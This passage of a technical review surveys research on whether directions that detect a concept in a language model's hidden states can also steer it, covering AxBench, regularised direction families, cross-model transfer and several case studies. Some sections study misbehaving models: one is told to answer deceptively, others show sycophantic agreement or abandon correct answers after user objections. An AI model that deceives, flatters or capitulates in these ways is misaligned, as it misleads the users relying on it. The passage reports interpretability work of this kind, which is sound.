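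Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 method trains one vector, w, to both detect and steer a concept. It scores each token by w·h, sets negative scores to zero, averages the highest few, and adds w to every hidden state in proportion to that average. Training makes responses that express the concept more likely when w is added this way, while a penalty keeps the remaining token scores low. The resulting vector detects about as well as the probe and has over five times its steering score. This is probably because many directions in a space of thousands of dimensions can rank nearly all the texts correctly, and ReFT-r1's training can find one that also changes the output, while a probe's training doesn't optimize for that effect.

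The supervised steering vector steered worst of all, even though the researchers trained it only to make the right responses more likely. They let its length vary because a fixed-length version was hard to steer with, so scale may explain part of the failure.

AxBench has weaknesses as a test of how well directions detect and control concepts. A classifier that only counts words reached an AUROC of 0.914, so vocabulary alone is enough to detect most of these concepts. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, so a mean difference may also include a difference in style between the two models. Because each method uses its own best steering strength, the methods can differ in how much they disturb the rest of the output.

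Sadeghi and Becker later tested keeping only the highest token score. In three other models, this gave an AUROC 0.04 to 0.10 lower than reading the last token did. However, they had fitted their directions to last tokens only, whereas Wu and colleagues fitted theirs to all tokens, so AxBench's scores may not be reduced in the same way.

### A family of directions

Comparing a few fixed directions shows which of them is best, but not whether a direction between them would be better. Sadeghi and Becker therefore score the whole regularised family (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, which runs from the discriminant direction at small λ to the mean-difference direction at large λ.

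They measure λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension of the hidden state. Raw values of λ would not be comparable across models, since τ is about 0.01 in LLaMA and several thousand in Gemma. At λ = τ, a direction in which texts of the same class vary by 100τ gets about a hundredth of the weight of a direction with almost no variance. At λ = 100τ, it gets about half the weight, so the correction for distractors is mild.

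The models are the instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and the main experiments use a layer slightly before the middle of each. The truthfulness data are the 817 questions of TruthfulQA with their true and false answers. The sentiment data are 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive. The researchers computed the directions from half of each dataset and tested them on the rest.

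The effect of steering on truthfulness is the change in the log-likelihood gap between the true answer and the most likely false answer. For sentiment, the prompt is the beginning of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect is the change in the log odds of eight positive words, such as "great", against eight negative ones.

Any direction can look effective if the push is strong enough, so Sadeghi and Becker compare all directions at the same level of side effect, K. K is the average KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without the push, measured on 200 Wikipedia sentences unrelated to the concept. They set K to the value that the mean difference produces at a fixed modest strength. The resulting values are small, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats.

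### Where each job works best

In all six combinations of model and concept, probing works best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering works best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to the mean difference.

The ranges in the table include every direction within one standard error of the best. The last two columns give steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect. For the final column, the researchers picked the best λ on one half of the test data and measured its effect on the other half.

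| Concept and model | Best λ for probing | Best λ for steering | Effect at λ = τ | Effect at the chosen λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | τ–3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 1.01 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ–316τ | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ–τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.07 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 1.56 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ–32τ | 1.00 | 1.27 |

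For truthfulness, steering with the probe changes the answers' likelihoods only 21–64% as much as steering with the mean difference when their side effects are equal, and no direction in the family clearly beats the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steers about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steers 27–56% better.

Gemma is the most extreme case. Its mean difference has an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, not far above guessing. Yet for truthfulness no other direction in the family steers much better, so a researcher who chose steering directions by AUROC would have rejected the mean difference despite its strong steering relative to the others.

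A simple model accounts for most of these results. Suppose the causal weights point along Δμ, so the behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along Δμ. A direction's effect relative to that of Δμ is then its cosine similarity with Δμ, multiplied by how much harder the researcher can push along it within the side-effect budget. At the probe end of the family, the cosine is 0.25 to 0.46, and the permitted push is only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. Probes disturb unrelated text less for a given length of push, but not by enough to make up for their low cosine similarity with Δμ.

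This model correctly predicts where steering peaks in all six combinations, but it underestimates how much the intermediate directions affect sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen. In Qwen at 100τ, for example, it predicts 1.19 times the mean difference's effect, but the measured effect is 1.51 times as large. Some of the steering perpendicular to Δμ must therefore affect sentiment too. The model's predictions are also too low for Gemma, because Gemma's Δμ has a large component that neither detects the concept nor changes the behaviour, which reduces every direction's cosine with Δμ.

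The choice of side-effect budget matters little. The best steering direction stayed at 3τ or beyond in every combination for budgets from a quarter to four times the original.

### Matching the texts

A complication in the sentiment results is that Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions at the end of the first 120 words of a review but steered at the end of a shorter prompt with "Overall, the experience was" attached. In a second experiment, they computed the sentiment directions from the steering prompts. For truthfulness, they removed an instruction that had appeared only in the steering prompt.

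| Concept and model, matched texts | Best λ for probing | Best λ for steering | Effect at λ = τ | Effect at the chosen λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | τ–3τ | 100τ–316τ | 0.29 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ–3τ | 100τ | 0.19 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ–τ | 3τ–10τ | 1.30 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 32τ | 100τ–316τ | 0.22 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ–10τ | 32τ–316τ | 0.34 | 1.31 |
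| Sentiment, Gemma | 3τ | 10τ–Δμ | 0.54 | 0.99 |

The advantage of intermediate directions for sentiment disappears in LLaMA and Gemma and shrinks in Qwen. The direction at λ = τ also becomes much weaker at steering sentiment, as it already was at steering truthfulness in LLaMA and Qwen. So the apparent exception for sentiment arose largely because the mean difference was computed on one kind of text and added to another. Covariance adjustment may have helped in the first experiment by removing some of what was specific to the ends of full reviews, though Sadeghi and Becker did not test this.

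Truthfulness in Gemma shows the opposite pattern. Without the instruction, the mean difference's effect drops from 0.56 to 0.19 nats, and even the direction at λ = τ steers better than the mean difference. The ratio of 1.87 is large mostly because the mean difference no longer steers well, not because the alternative is unusually good.

In all twelve rows of the two tables, steering peaks closer to the mean difference than probing does. Whether the mean difference itself is the best choice depends on the texts. The matched experiment doesn't show which change in the texts was responsible, because it also altered the layout of the TruthfulQA prompts and shortened the reviews to 24 words.

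### Other layers and another way to push

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the original comparison at ten depths in each model, covering 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Directions closer to the mean difference steered better in 59 of them. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference did not steer at all.

The sweep also shows that truthfulness in LLaMA remains easy to detect in later layers but becomes much harder to steer. The best AUROC is 0.946 at layer 10 and 0.937 at layer 28, while the effect of steering along the mean difference falls from 0.455 to 0.011 nats. This comparison is rough because the two layers have different side-effect budgets, but the budgets are unlikely to explain a fortyfold drop. Sentiment steering in LLaMA, by contrast, is slightly stronger at layer 28 than at any other layer tested.

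Intermediate directions beat the mean difference for truthfulness at some layers, including layers 16 and 18 of LLaMA, but not at the layers used in the main experiments. A team that wants the strongest direction would have to search at the layer it plans to steer.

Steering can also rotate the hidden state toward a direction, which keeps the state's length constant, instead of adding a vector. In two of the six combinations, rotation never reached the required side effect. In the other four, steering peaked at 3τ to 32τ, again closer to the mean difference than probing did. The rotation method included a gate that varied the rotation's strength with the hidden state. In LLaMA and Qwen, the gate opened wider on the test prompts than on neutral text for some intermediate directions, which gave those directions an unfair advantage over the mean difference.

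### Carrying directions between models

Models differ in their coordinates and often in the size of their hidden states, so a direction found in one can't be used directly in another. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the hidden states of each pair of models, using Wikipedia text without concept labels. If h_B ≈ M h_A + b, where h_A and h_B are the hidden states of models A and B, then shifting h_A by δ shifts the mapped state by Mδ, because b cancels. Multiplying a steering vector for model A by M therefore gives the corresponding vector for model B.

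A probe needs the map in the other direction. If h_A ≈ N h_B + c, then

w·h_A ≈ (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c,

so the probe for model B is Nᵀw, and the constant doesn't affect its ranking of texts. These are the two kinds of mathematical object that Yao and colleagues distinguished, and confusing them has a practical cost. Probes carried into Gemma as if they were steering vectors lost almost all of their accuracy. When the researchers carried Gemma's mean differences into the other models as if they were probes, they had almost no steering effect there. Carried correctly, they had 62–81% of the effect of the other models' own mean differences.

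When each direction was transferred to the receiving model in the right way, probes reached 81–91% of that model's own above-chance AUROC, and mean differences reached 44–93% of its own steering effect. The percentage was higher for probes in 11 of the 12 combinations of model pair and concept.

The gap is less certain than it looks from these figures. When an AUROC is close to 1, a probe can lose a third of the separation between classes and still keep about 85% of its above-chance AUROC. The probes kept 65–79% of the separation and were ahead in 9 of the 12 combinations by that measure. The maps also explained only 13–47% of the variation in the concept texts, so they may have caused some of the loss in steering effect. Nine combinations were inconclusive under criteria that Sadeghi and Becker fixed in advance, and all twelve come from the same three models.

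In two cases, a transferred sentiment vector steered Gemma about 70% as strongly as Gemma's own mean difference did, even though the cosine similarity between the two vectors was slightly negative. Most of Gemma's mean difference does not carry sentiment, so another vector can point away from it overall and still align with the part that does. Cosine similarity alone would have suggested that the transfer had failed.

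### Using a probe to decide when to steer

Their last experiment uses the probe and the steering vector for separate tasks. Each model answered 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset six times, once by always choosing the most likely token and five times by sampling. It could also reply "I don't know". The concept was "unknown", which applied to questions the model never got right in its six attempts.

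Adding the mean difference for "unknown" made the models abstain more often on questions they would otherwise have answered wrongly. For uncertain errors, where the wrong answer came up in at most two of the five samples, abstention rose by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. For confident errors, where it came up in at least four, abstention rose by only 2 to 5 points. A random direction with the same side effect affected the uncertain errors much less.

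The choice of direction mattered less here than it did for truthfulness. In LLaMA, the probe's direction raised abstention on uncertain errors by 32 points, clearly less than the mean difference did. In the other two models, the two directions raised it by nearly the same amount.

The researchers then steered only the questions that the probe flagged. They compared this with steering every question at a lower strength, chosen so that both methods turned the same number of correct answers into abstentions. Abstention on uncertain errors rose more with the probe in all three models, by 29 points versus 25 in LLaMA, 25 versus 12 in Qwen, and 17 versus 15 in Gemma. Flagging questions by the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer, which doesn't require probing hidden states, worked better than the probe in LLaMA and worse in Qwen.

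These experiments cover three concepts, and the researchers derived the truthfulness directions from the same dataset they used to test them. A change in the likelihood of an answer need not change the answer the model gives. Equal side effects on Wikipedia sentences also don't guarantee equal disruption on the task. AxBench addresses some of these gaps by using hundreds of concepts, generated replies and trained probes. There too, the mean difference steered better than the probe.

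### One method for both jobs

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, report strong results on both detection and steering with vectors from a single procedure, the Recursive Feature Machine. It starts with a nonlinear predictor f that classifies a hidden state by its similarity to labelled examples. It then computes

M = average of ∇f(h) ∇f(h)ᵀ,

where ∇f(h) is the direction in which a small change to h raises the prediction most. The next round uses M to measure similarity, so that differences in directions relevant to the label count for more. After several rounds, the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue becomes the concept vector.

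If f were linear, with f(h) = w·h, every gradient would equal w and the concept vector would be the probe's weight vector. The procedure is therefore a nonlinear version of the filter, and the theory does not guarantee that the vector it produces will steer well.

However, Beaglehole and colleagues use the concept vectors differently for detection and steering. For detection, they project each layer's hidden states onto that layer's concept vectors, then train a second predictor on the results. On one hallucination benchmark, this raised accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B from 91.6% with the best single layer to 93.8%. For steering, they add one vector at each layer, without the second predictor.

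Steering experiments with the Recursive Feature Machine seem to contradict AxBench. In one, two models had to restate a Python program while being steered with a vector for JavaScript, and GPT-4o graded the translations. Vectors from the Recursive Feature Machine, linear regression and logistic regression all did better than the mean difference. For translation between human languages, the methods performed about equally well.

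The examples also show the effect of a less specific vector. When steered with a vector for the physicist Isaac Newton, Llama described the American football player Cam Newton as the English mathematician who wrote the *Principia*. In the reverse case, the linear regression vector for Cam Newton led to a description that mixed the two men, in which Newton discovered the laws of motion and invented the first baseball in 1876.

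Part of the conflict may come from the labels "regression" and "mean difference". Linear regression on a yes-or-no label, with the usual penalty on the squared weights, gives a direction in the family that Sadeghi and Becker studied. Depending on the penalty, a regression vector can therefore fall in the region where steering works best or close to the best probe. The tasks also differ, since Beaglehole and colleagues steered many layers at once.

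If steering with a predictive vector works, the vector has a large enough component along some direction that changes the behaviour, but another vector may steer better. In LLaMA, the direction at λ = τ had about a fifth of the mean difference's effect on truthfulness. Steering more strongly along it would increase that effect but also cause larger side effects. Someone who tested only that direction could reasonably conclude that the probe works for steering.

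Beaglehole and colleagues call it surprising that directions which distinguish concepts can also steer them. They give the example of two long, narrow classes lying side by side. A shift could turn one class into the other even though they overlap almost completely along the direction of the shift. Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness, which has an AUROC of 0.60, is close to this case.

The approach works for a wide range of concepts. A later version of the research, published in *Science* in February 2026, covered 512 concepts, including fears, moods and places, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026). Finding a concept's vectors took fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on one graphics processor, and newer and larger models were easier to steer. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language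 Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) also uses the Recursive Feature Machine to extract steering vectors, along with mean differences, principal components, and linear and logistic regression.

Detection and steering performance can also correlate when researchers compare behaviours rather than directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examined 36 behaviours and personality traits in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering with the mean difference was more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were better separated along that direction. This is compatible with Sadeghi and Becker's results, because a cleanly represented behaviour may be easier to steer than a vaguely represented one even if the best direction for steering each behaviour is not its best probe.

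Using AUROC to choose where to steer is risky. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* uses the same directions as probes and steering vectors, and uses the layer with the highest AUROC for all its experiments. At the earliest training checkpoints, when the model was still close to its random starting point, those directions already separated harmful prompts from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of about 0.9. The two sets of prompts probably differ enough in vocabulary that an almost untrained network can tell them apart before it has learned any response to harmfulness that steering could change.

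## Concepts that can be read but not steered, and the reverse

A direction that detects a concept well often has some steering effect, even if another direction steers better. In several studies of single concepts, though, pushing along the direction that detected the concept didn't change the model's behaviour or moved it the wrong way. If the model doesn't use the information along that direction, no modest push along it will help, but if the researchers pushed at the wrong layer, pushing at a different layer may be enough.

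### Fake entities and output format

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 2-2B-it, an instruction-tuned model with 26 layers, on 50 questions about things that don't exist, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 about real things. From layer 5 on, a linear probe separated the two sets perfectly (AUROC 1.000), yet the model still invented answers to about 70% of the questions about nonexistent things. The signal probably isn't just a reaction to odd spellings, because one attention head also separated obscure real entities from well-known ones (AUROC 0.993).

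The experiment compared three directions. One was the difference between the mean hidden states for fake and real entities. The other two came from the model's output vectors for words that often begin an answer. The cautious direction was the average output vector for words such as "Unfortunately" and "There", minus the average for words such as "The" and "Paris". The refusal direction contrasted words such as "No" and "cannot" with words such as "Yes" and "is".

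| Direction | AUROC for fake entities | Cosine with refusal direction | Result of adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 1.000 | −0.06 | Fewer refusals |
| Cautious direction | About 1 | 0.12 | Invented answers fell from about 70% to 40% |
| Refusal direction | About 0.7 | 1 | More refusals |

Two unrelated directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude, so both detectors are nearly at right angles to the refusal direction. The mean difference failed most clearly, because it detected fake entities perfectly but adding it made the model invent answers more often.

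The cautious and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.12 to 0.20 in four models from three families. Galeone and colleagues treat this small positive value as a stable signature of the gap between detection and control. Their word lists may explain part of it, because both directions add the output vector for "I" and subtract the one for "The", and they used the same lists for all four models.

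Output format was their example of a concept that the same direction both detects and controls. When asked for JSON, a text format for data, the model always wrapped its answer in a code fence, the marks that set off code in a document. The researchers subtracted the output vector for the fence from the output vector for an opening brace, the character that begins plain JSON. Scores along the resulting direction separated fenced answers from plain ones. Adding it at layers 20 to 25 removed the fence from every answer to a set of simple arithmetic questions, and the answers stayed correct. The added vector was only 0.6% as long as the hidden state, and none of 100 random directions had the same effect.

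This success is unsurprising because, at the last layer, the difference between two tokens' output vectors can be used both to measure their relative odds and to change them. Fenced and plain answers differ in their first token, so the concept and the behaviour are almost the same here.

### Why the angle does not predict steering

Galeone and colleagues rejected the use of cosine similarity between a concept's detector and control directions as a way to predict steering without running the experiment. Format had a cosine similarity of 1 only because they had used one vector in both roles. When they built a format detector from activations instead, it too was nearly at right angles to format's control direction. The cosine similarity was therefore near zero both for a concept that is easy to steer and for one that is not.

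The angle between a detector and one direction that steers doesn't tell us whether the detector also steers, unless that steering direction lies along γ, the vector of causal weights. In the linear model of steering, a push v changes the behaviour by γ·v. If γ is (1, 1), pushes along (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same effect, although they are at right angles.

A small test on 20 fake entities is consistent with this. The model refused 60% of the questions without steering, 85% when steered along the cautious direction (the detector), and 80% when steered along the part of the refusal direction orthogonal to the cautious one. Twenty questions are too few to rank the directions, but the results give no evidence that the refusal direction steered better than the detector.

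The researchers also tried directions in between, using

d(θ) = cos θ · d₁ + sin θ · d₂,

where d₁ is the cautious direction and d₂ is the part of the refusal direction at right angles to it. At θ = 15 degrees, the result still has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the detector, while its cosine similarity with the refusal direction rises from 0.12 to 0.37. They tested this rotated direction on 115 harder questions:

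| Questions | Refused without steering | Refused with the rotated direction |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with obviously invented names | 40% | 73% |
| 30 with plausible inventions, such as the "Treaty of Valmora" | 13% | 60% |
| 55 about real things | 0% | 1.8% |

Pushing along the rotated direction clearly made the model refuse more fake questions, though it also wrongly refused one real question. But the researchers compared this with no steering, not with pushing along the unrotated detector at the same strength, so the results don't show that the rotation helped.

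Instead of using the angle, they suggest checking whether the direction that steers a behaviour also detects it. The format direction detects its behaviour with an AUROC near 1, but the refusal direction detects fake entities only weakly. This check requires a working steering direction, so it can help explain a steering result but can't replace the steering experiment. The evidence for it also covers only two behaviours.

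### Information the model may not use

The simplest explanation for failed steering is that later layers don't use what the probe detects. Galeone and colleagues report some evidence of this near Gemma's output. There, the model's top candidate for the next token after the Norlandia question was "Nor", the start of the invented name, with a probability of about 99%. Removing the component along the cautious direction barely changed that probability.

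Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested the explanation on the realization effect, a pattern from behavioural economics. People who have lost money tend to take more risk while the loss is only on paper, and less once they have settled it. The researchers wrote 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether a gain or loss was settled, and computed the mean difference at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B. On new pairs of the same kind, the settled prompt scored higher 91–93% of the time.

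They then added this direction while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and rated its appetite for risk from 1 to 5. They tried four strengths toward "settled" and one toward "on paper". The median change was zero for both answers at every strength. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they steered toward "settled" or "on paper", so the small changes did not track the concept. The direction also did not predict the model's unsteered choices. Within matched pairs, the difference in score correlated at 0.07 with the difference in wager and hardly at all with the difference in risk rating.

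Walsh and Barkett think the direction probably tracks the meaning of the prompt but does not affect the model's choice of a number, which may depend more on learned defaults and on figures in the prompt. If it did affect that choice, steering in opposite directions should have had opposite effects, even if both were weak. However, the direction detected the concept less well on the casino and investment prompts used for steering, where it ordered 81% of the pairs correctly, and when asked, the model labeled those scenarios correctly as realized or paper only 52% of the time. The model may therefore have lacked a usable version of the concept for any task, not just for betting. Walsh and Barkett also steered at only one layer and one token position.

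A probe can also mix information that the model uses with information that it ignores. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and studied a truth direction in the model. The direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98, and ablating it changed 18% of the answers, so the answers depended on it. To find which parts of the direction mattered, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to divide the hidden state into 16,384 features.

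They ranked the features in two ways: by how strongly the probe weights them, and by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists, though chance alone would give about two. They then removed 16 features at a time:

| Features removed | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by probe weight and activity together | 17.6% | 39.9% |
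| High on both lists | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Largest probe weights | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Largest gradients | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing features that were high on both lists changed twice as many answers as removing those with the largest probe weights, but shifted the probe's score less than a third as much. Judging the two edits by the probe's score would therefore have ranked the one that changed fewer answers first.

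However, the probe was a reasonable guide once the researchers accounted for how often each feature was active. A feature with a large weight contributes little to the probe's score if it is rarely active. Removing the features that contributed most to that score changed nearly as many answers as removing the whole direction. The gap between used and unused features was also narrower on statements that the researchers had held out when making the rankings. On those statements, removing the features high on both lists changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for an equal number that were high only on the probe's list.

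None of these interventions made the model honest. In one run, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features affected which word the model chose, but not whether it followed the instruction to deceive.

### Detection and action as different concepts

Recognising that Norlandia doesn't exist is different from declining to answer a question about it. A model could recognise that Norlandia is invented and answer as if it were real, or refuse for an unrelated reason. Two different concepts can have directions at right angles even in a model where one reliably leads to the other, because later layers can link them. The low cosine similarity in the fake-entity study is therefore surprising only if one assumes that detection and refusal are the same concept.

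This explains the angle better than it explains the failed steering. If Gemma converted "this entity is fake" into refusals, adding the mean difference should have produced more refusals, but it produced fewer. Either the conversion is weak in this model, or the mean difference also captures other ways in which the two sets of prompts differ. Galeone and colleagues favour the second explanation because the words that the direction promotes had no clear meaning in common.

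A probe can also read a concept at a different time from when the behaviour occurs. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) examines wrong answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to medical exam questions it could usually answer. It labels an error "overthinking" if at least six of ten sampled answers to the question were correct but a long chain of reasoning led to a wrong one. At the last token of the finished answer, a probe distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, while always guessing the more common class would give 66.7%. At the end of the question, before the model wrote anything, a similar probe reached only 54.4%, where guessing would give 50%.

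Most of the signal therefore appears while the model is writing, and the probe may be detecting a consequence of the error. In psychometric terms, the hidden state at the end of the answer is a reflective indicator of a failure that has already happened. Adding the same direction earlier, while the model is still reasoning, won't necessarily prevent the failure.

Liu tried 29 combinations of vectors, layers and strengths, and none reliably raised accuracy on the 1,273 test questions. In three conditions that Liu examined closely, steering changed 38–56% of the answers, but harmful changes were at least as common as helpful ones. Adding the component common to all the error types, in the direction of correct answers, lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. The same code steered refusal, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the failure.

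The study also compared trained probe weights with mean differences between correct answers and each type of error. The two kinds of vector were almost equally accurate at sorting errors into three types (51.2% and 51.5%, where chance is 33.3%), although their cosine similarities were only 0.23 to 0.54. Steering failed with both, so replacing the filter (the probe weights) with the pattern (the mean difference) does not help if neither corresponds to something that adding a fixed vector can correct.

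Ablating the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while ablating random directions made almost no difference on average, so the direction is not simply unused. Liu found that about 88% of it overlapped with the direction that separates correct from incorrect answers in general. Liu suggests that it shares space with computations the model needs for medical reasoning, but could not rule out that it is a necessary part of those computations. A small nonlinear network trained to adjust the hidden state did raise accuracy, by 2.8 points, so the failure applies to fixed linear pushes rather than to every intervention.

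A related probe still helped decide which answers to trust. It scored finished answers for correctness with an AUROC of 0.61 on the test questions, compared with 0.57 for the best of five uncertainty measures that, like the probe, needed only one answer. Keeping the 60% of answers with the highest probe scores raised accuracy by 5.5 points, to 72.3%.

A steering direction for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts, can fail to separate behaviors that the hidden states distinguish. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct represents sycophantic agreement and agreement with true statements in largely separate subspaces, but that the steering direction, the mean difference between disagreement and agreement, projects equally onto both. Adding this direction reduced sycophantic agreement by 89% and agreement with true statements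 by 14%.

Steering works much better when the concept and the behaviour are nearly the same. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) took the principal component of the hidden states that best separated English from Chinese sentences and added it at layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B. This made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length. Language directions could also change the output language in six other models. Models normally continue in the language of the text so far, so a direction that identifies the current language is close to one that controls the language of the next word.

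### Steering without decoding

The opposite mismatch, where steering works but decoding fails, can also arise from comparing different concepts. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task without seeing examples of it. Nadaf built one for naming capitals by averaging the hidden states for prompts with correct country–capital pairs and subtracting the average for prompts with incorrect pairs.

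For decoding, the study used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an earlier hidden state to see which tokens it favours. Nadaf counted an answer as decodable if the right token was among the top ten for more than 10% of questions at some layer. Steering counted as successful if accuracy exceeded 10%. With 12 tasks and six models, there were 72 cases:

| | Steering succeeded | Steering failed |
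|---|---|---|
| Logit lens found the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens did not find it | 10 | 1 |

In most of the mismatches, steering worked but the answer could not be decoded, the opposite of what Nadaf had expected. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, steering produced the right capital for up to 88% of countries, while the logit lens decoded it for at most 5.6%. Function vectors worked best in early layers, typically 2 to 8, whereas the logit lens decoded answers mainly in layers 28 to 32.

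A function vector specifies a task, whereas the logit lens is used to look for an answer. "Name the capital" is the same task for France and Japan, so its vector can't contain both answers. Applying the output layer to the vectors gave unrelated tokens, even for some vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy. Nadaf concludes that function vectors encode instructions rather than answers. If so, the task may well be decodable. The vector is a mean difference between hidden states, and a probe trained to recognise the task might find it easily, but Nadaf did not use trained probes, to avoid introducing learned parameters.

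The scoring rules may also account for some of the gap. On the capitals task, steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, but the lens was scored only on the next token. Nadaf also applied the lens to hidden states from the unsteered model. At the last layer, where the lens did best on capitals, it gives the model's own next-token prediction, so a low score there means the unsteered model would have generated something other than the answer next.

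Nadaf then applied the lens to steered hidden states. In Llama, the lens still found the capital for at most 7.8% of countries, possibly because the answer often came a few tokens later. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, steering raised the lens's success rate at finding the colours of objects from 1% to as much as 92%. Someone using the logit lens to detect steering would therefore have seen it in Mistral but could have missed it in Llama.

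### Several copies of one concept

A model may use a concept but read it from a different direction than the one the probe found. Llama-3.2-1B may be an example. Its cautious and refusal directions were also nearly at right angles (cosine similarity 0.20), but it refused every question about a fake entity while answering those about real ones. It could not have refused selectively unless information about which entities were fake reached its output. Galeone and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the information may travel along another detection direction or a nonlinear route. They still take the result as evidence that detecting and acting are independent faculties, which seems too strong.

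Wattenberg and Viégas suggested that such duplicate directions, which they call echo features, may be a cause of the predict/control discrepancy. In their toxicity example, v marks toxicity in the current token and Av marks it in the previous one. A probe trained on many positions might learn v + Av, while the final-word probe would learn only Av, and both could be accurate.

Suppose that v and Av are at right angles and have length 1, and that later layers respond five times as strongly to v:

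| Push of length 1 | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|
| Along Av | 0.20 |
| Along v + Av | 0.85 |
| Along v | 1.00 |
| Along 5v + Av | 1.02 |

A team that steered with the final-word probe would get a fifth of the effect that v produces, and might conclude that the model hardly uses the concept.

This hypothesis could explain why Gemma's two detectors for fake entities had a cosine similarity of only 0.11, but there are other possible explanations. With 100 questions and 2,304 dimensions, many directions can separate the two sets even if the model stores the concept only once. Parts of the vectors may also have no effect on the output, since different steering vectors can produce the same behaviour. None of these case studies tested for echo features, which would require working out what a particular attention layer copies, then steering along the original and the copy separately.

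### Weak probes

Steering might also fail because the probe barely detects the concept. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied capitulation, in which a model abandons a correct answer after the user objects. They computed the average difference between hidden states before the model gave in and before it held firm, comparing only responses to the same question. Before collecting data, they decided that a usable direction must have an AUROC of at least 0.70. They then ablated the direction at every layer in three models and measured how often correct answers became wrong after an objection:

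| Model | AUROC | Change in answer flips, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Only the strongest direction had a clear effect, reducing flips from 17.8% to 13.0%. The weakest had still passed a permutation test, in which the researchers shuffled the labels to see what scores chance would produce. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality, not its statistical significance, predicts whether the model uses the direction.

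Three models are too few to give that rule much support, especially since they also differ in size and family. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes a reduction of 4.8 points, so its direction could have the same effect as the strongest one. The result for Llama is more informative because its interval excludes an effect that large. The researchers had planned a fourth test on Qwen2.5-14B, whose direction had an AUROC of 0.720, but postponed it because of cost.

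The AUROCs may also overstate how well the directions detect capitulation itself. The researchers used four types of objection, such as doubting the answer or expressing disappointment, so the responses they compared usually followed differently worded objections. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57% of the attention heads in the first layer separated capitulation from resistance better than their individual chance thresholds. That layer is too early to represent whether the model will give in, so Aamir and Bin Adil attribute part of the signal to the wording of the objections.

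In the fake-entity result, the mean difference had a perfect AUROC but steered the wrong way, so weak detection can't explain the failure. Weak detection also doesn't rule out steering, since Gemma's truthfulness mean difference detected the concept poorly but steered better than the best probe in the main comparison across a family of directions. When researchers compare similar directions for the same concept, a high AUROC may make a causal role more likely, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

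### The wrong layer

Finally, a direction may steer well at one layer and do almost nothing at the layer where a probe is most accurate. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, compared layers in three omni-modal models, which process text, sound and images together. At each layer, they measured how well probes could read emotions and how much adding an emotion direction changed the tone of the generated text, as judged by a separate classifier.

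| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

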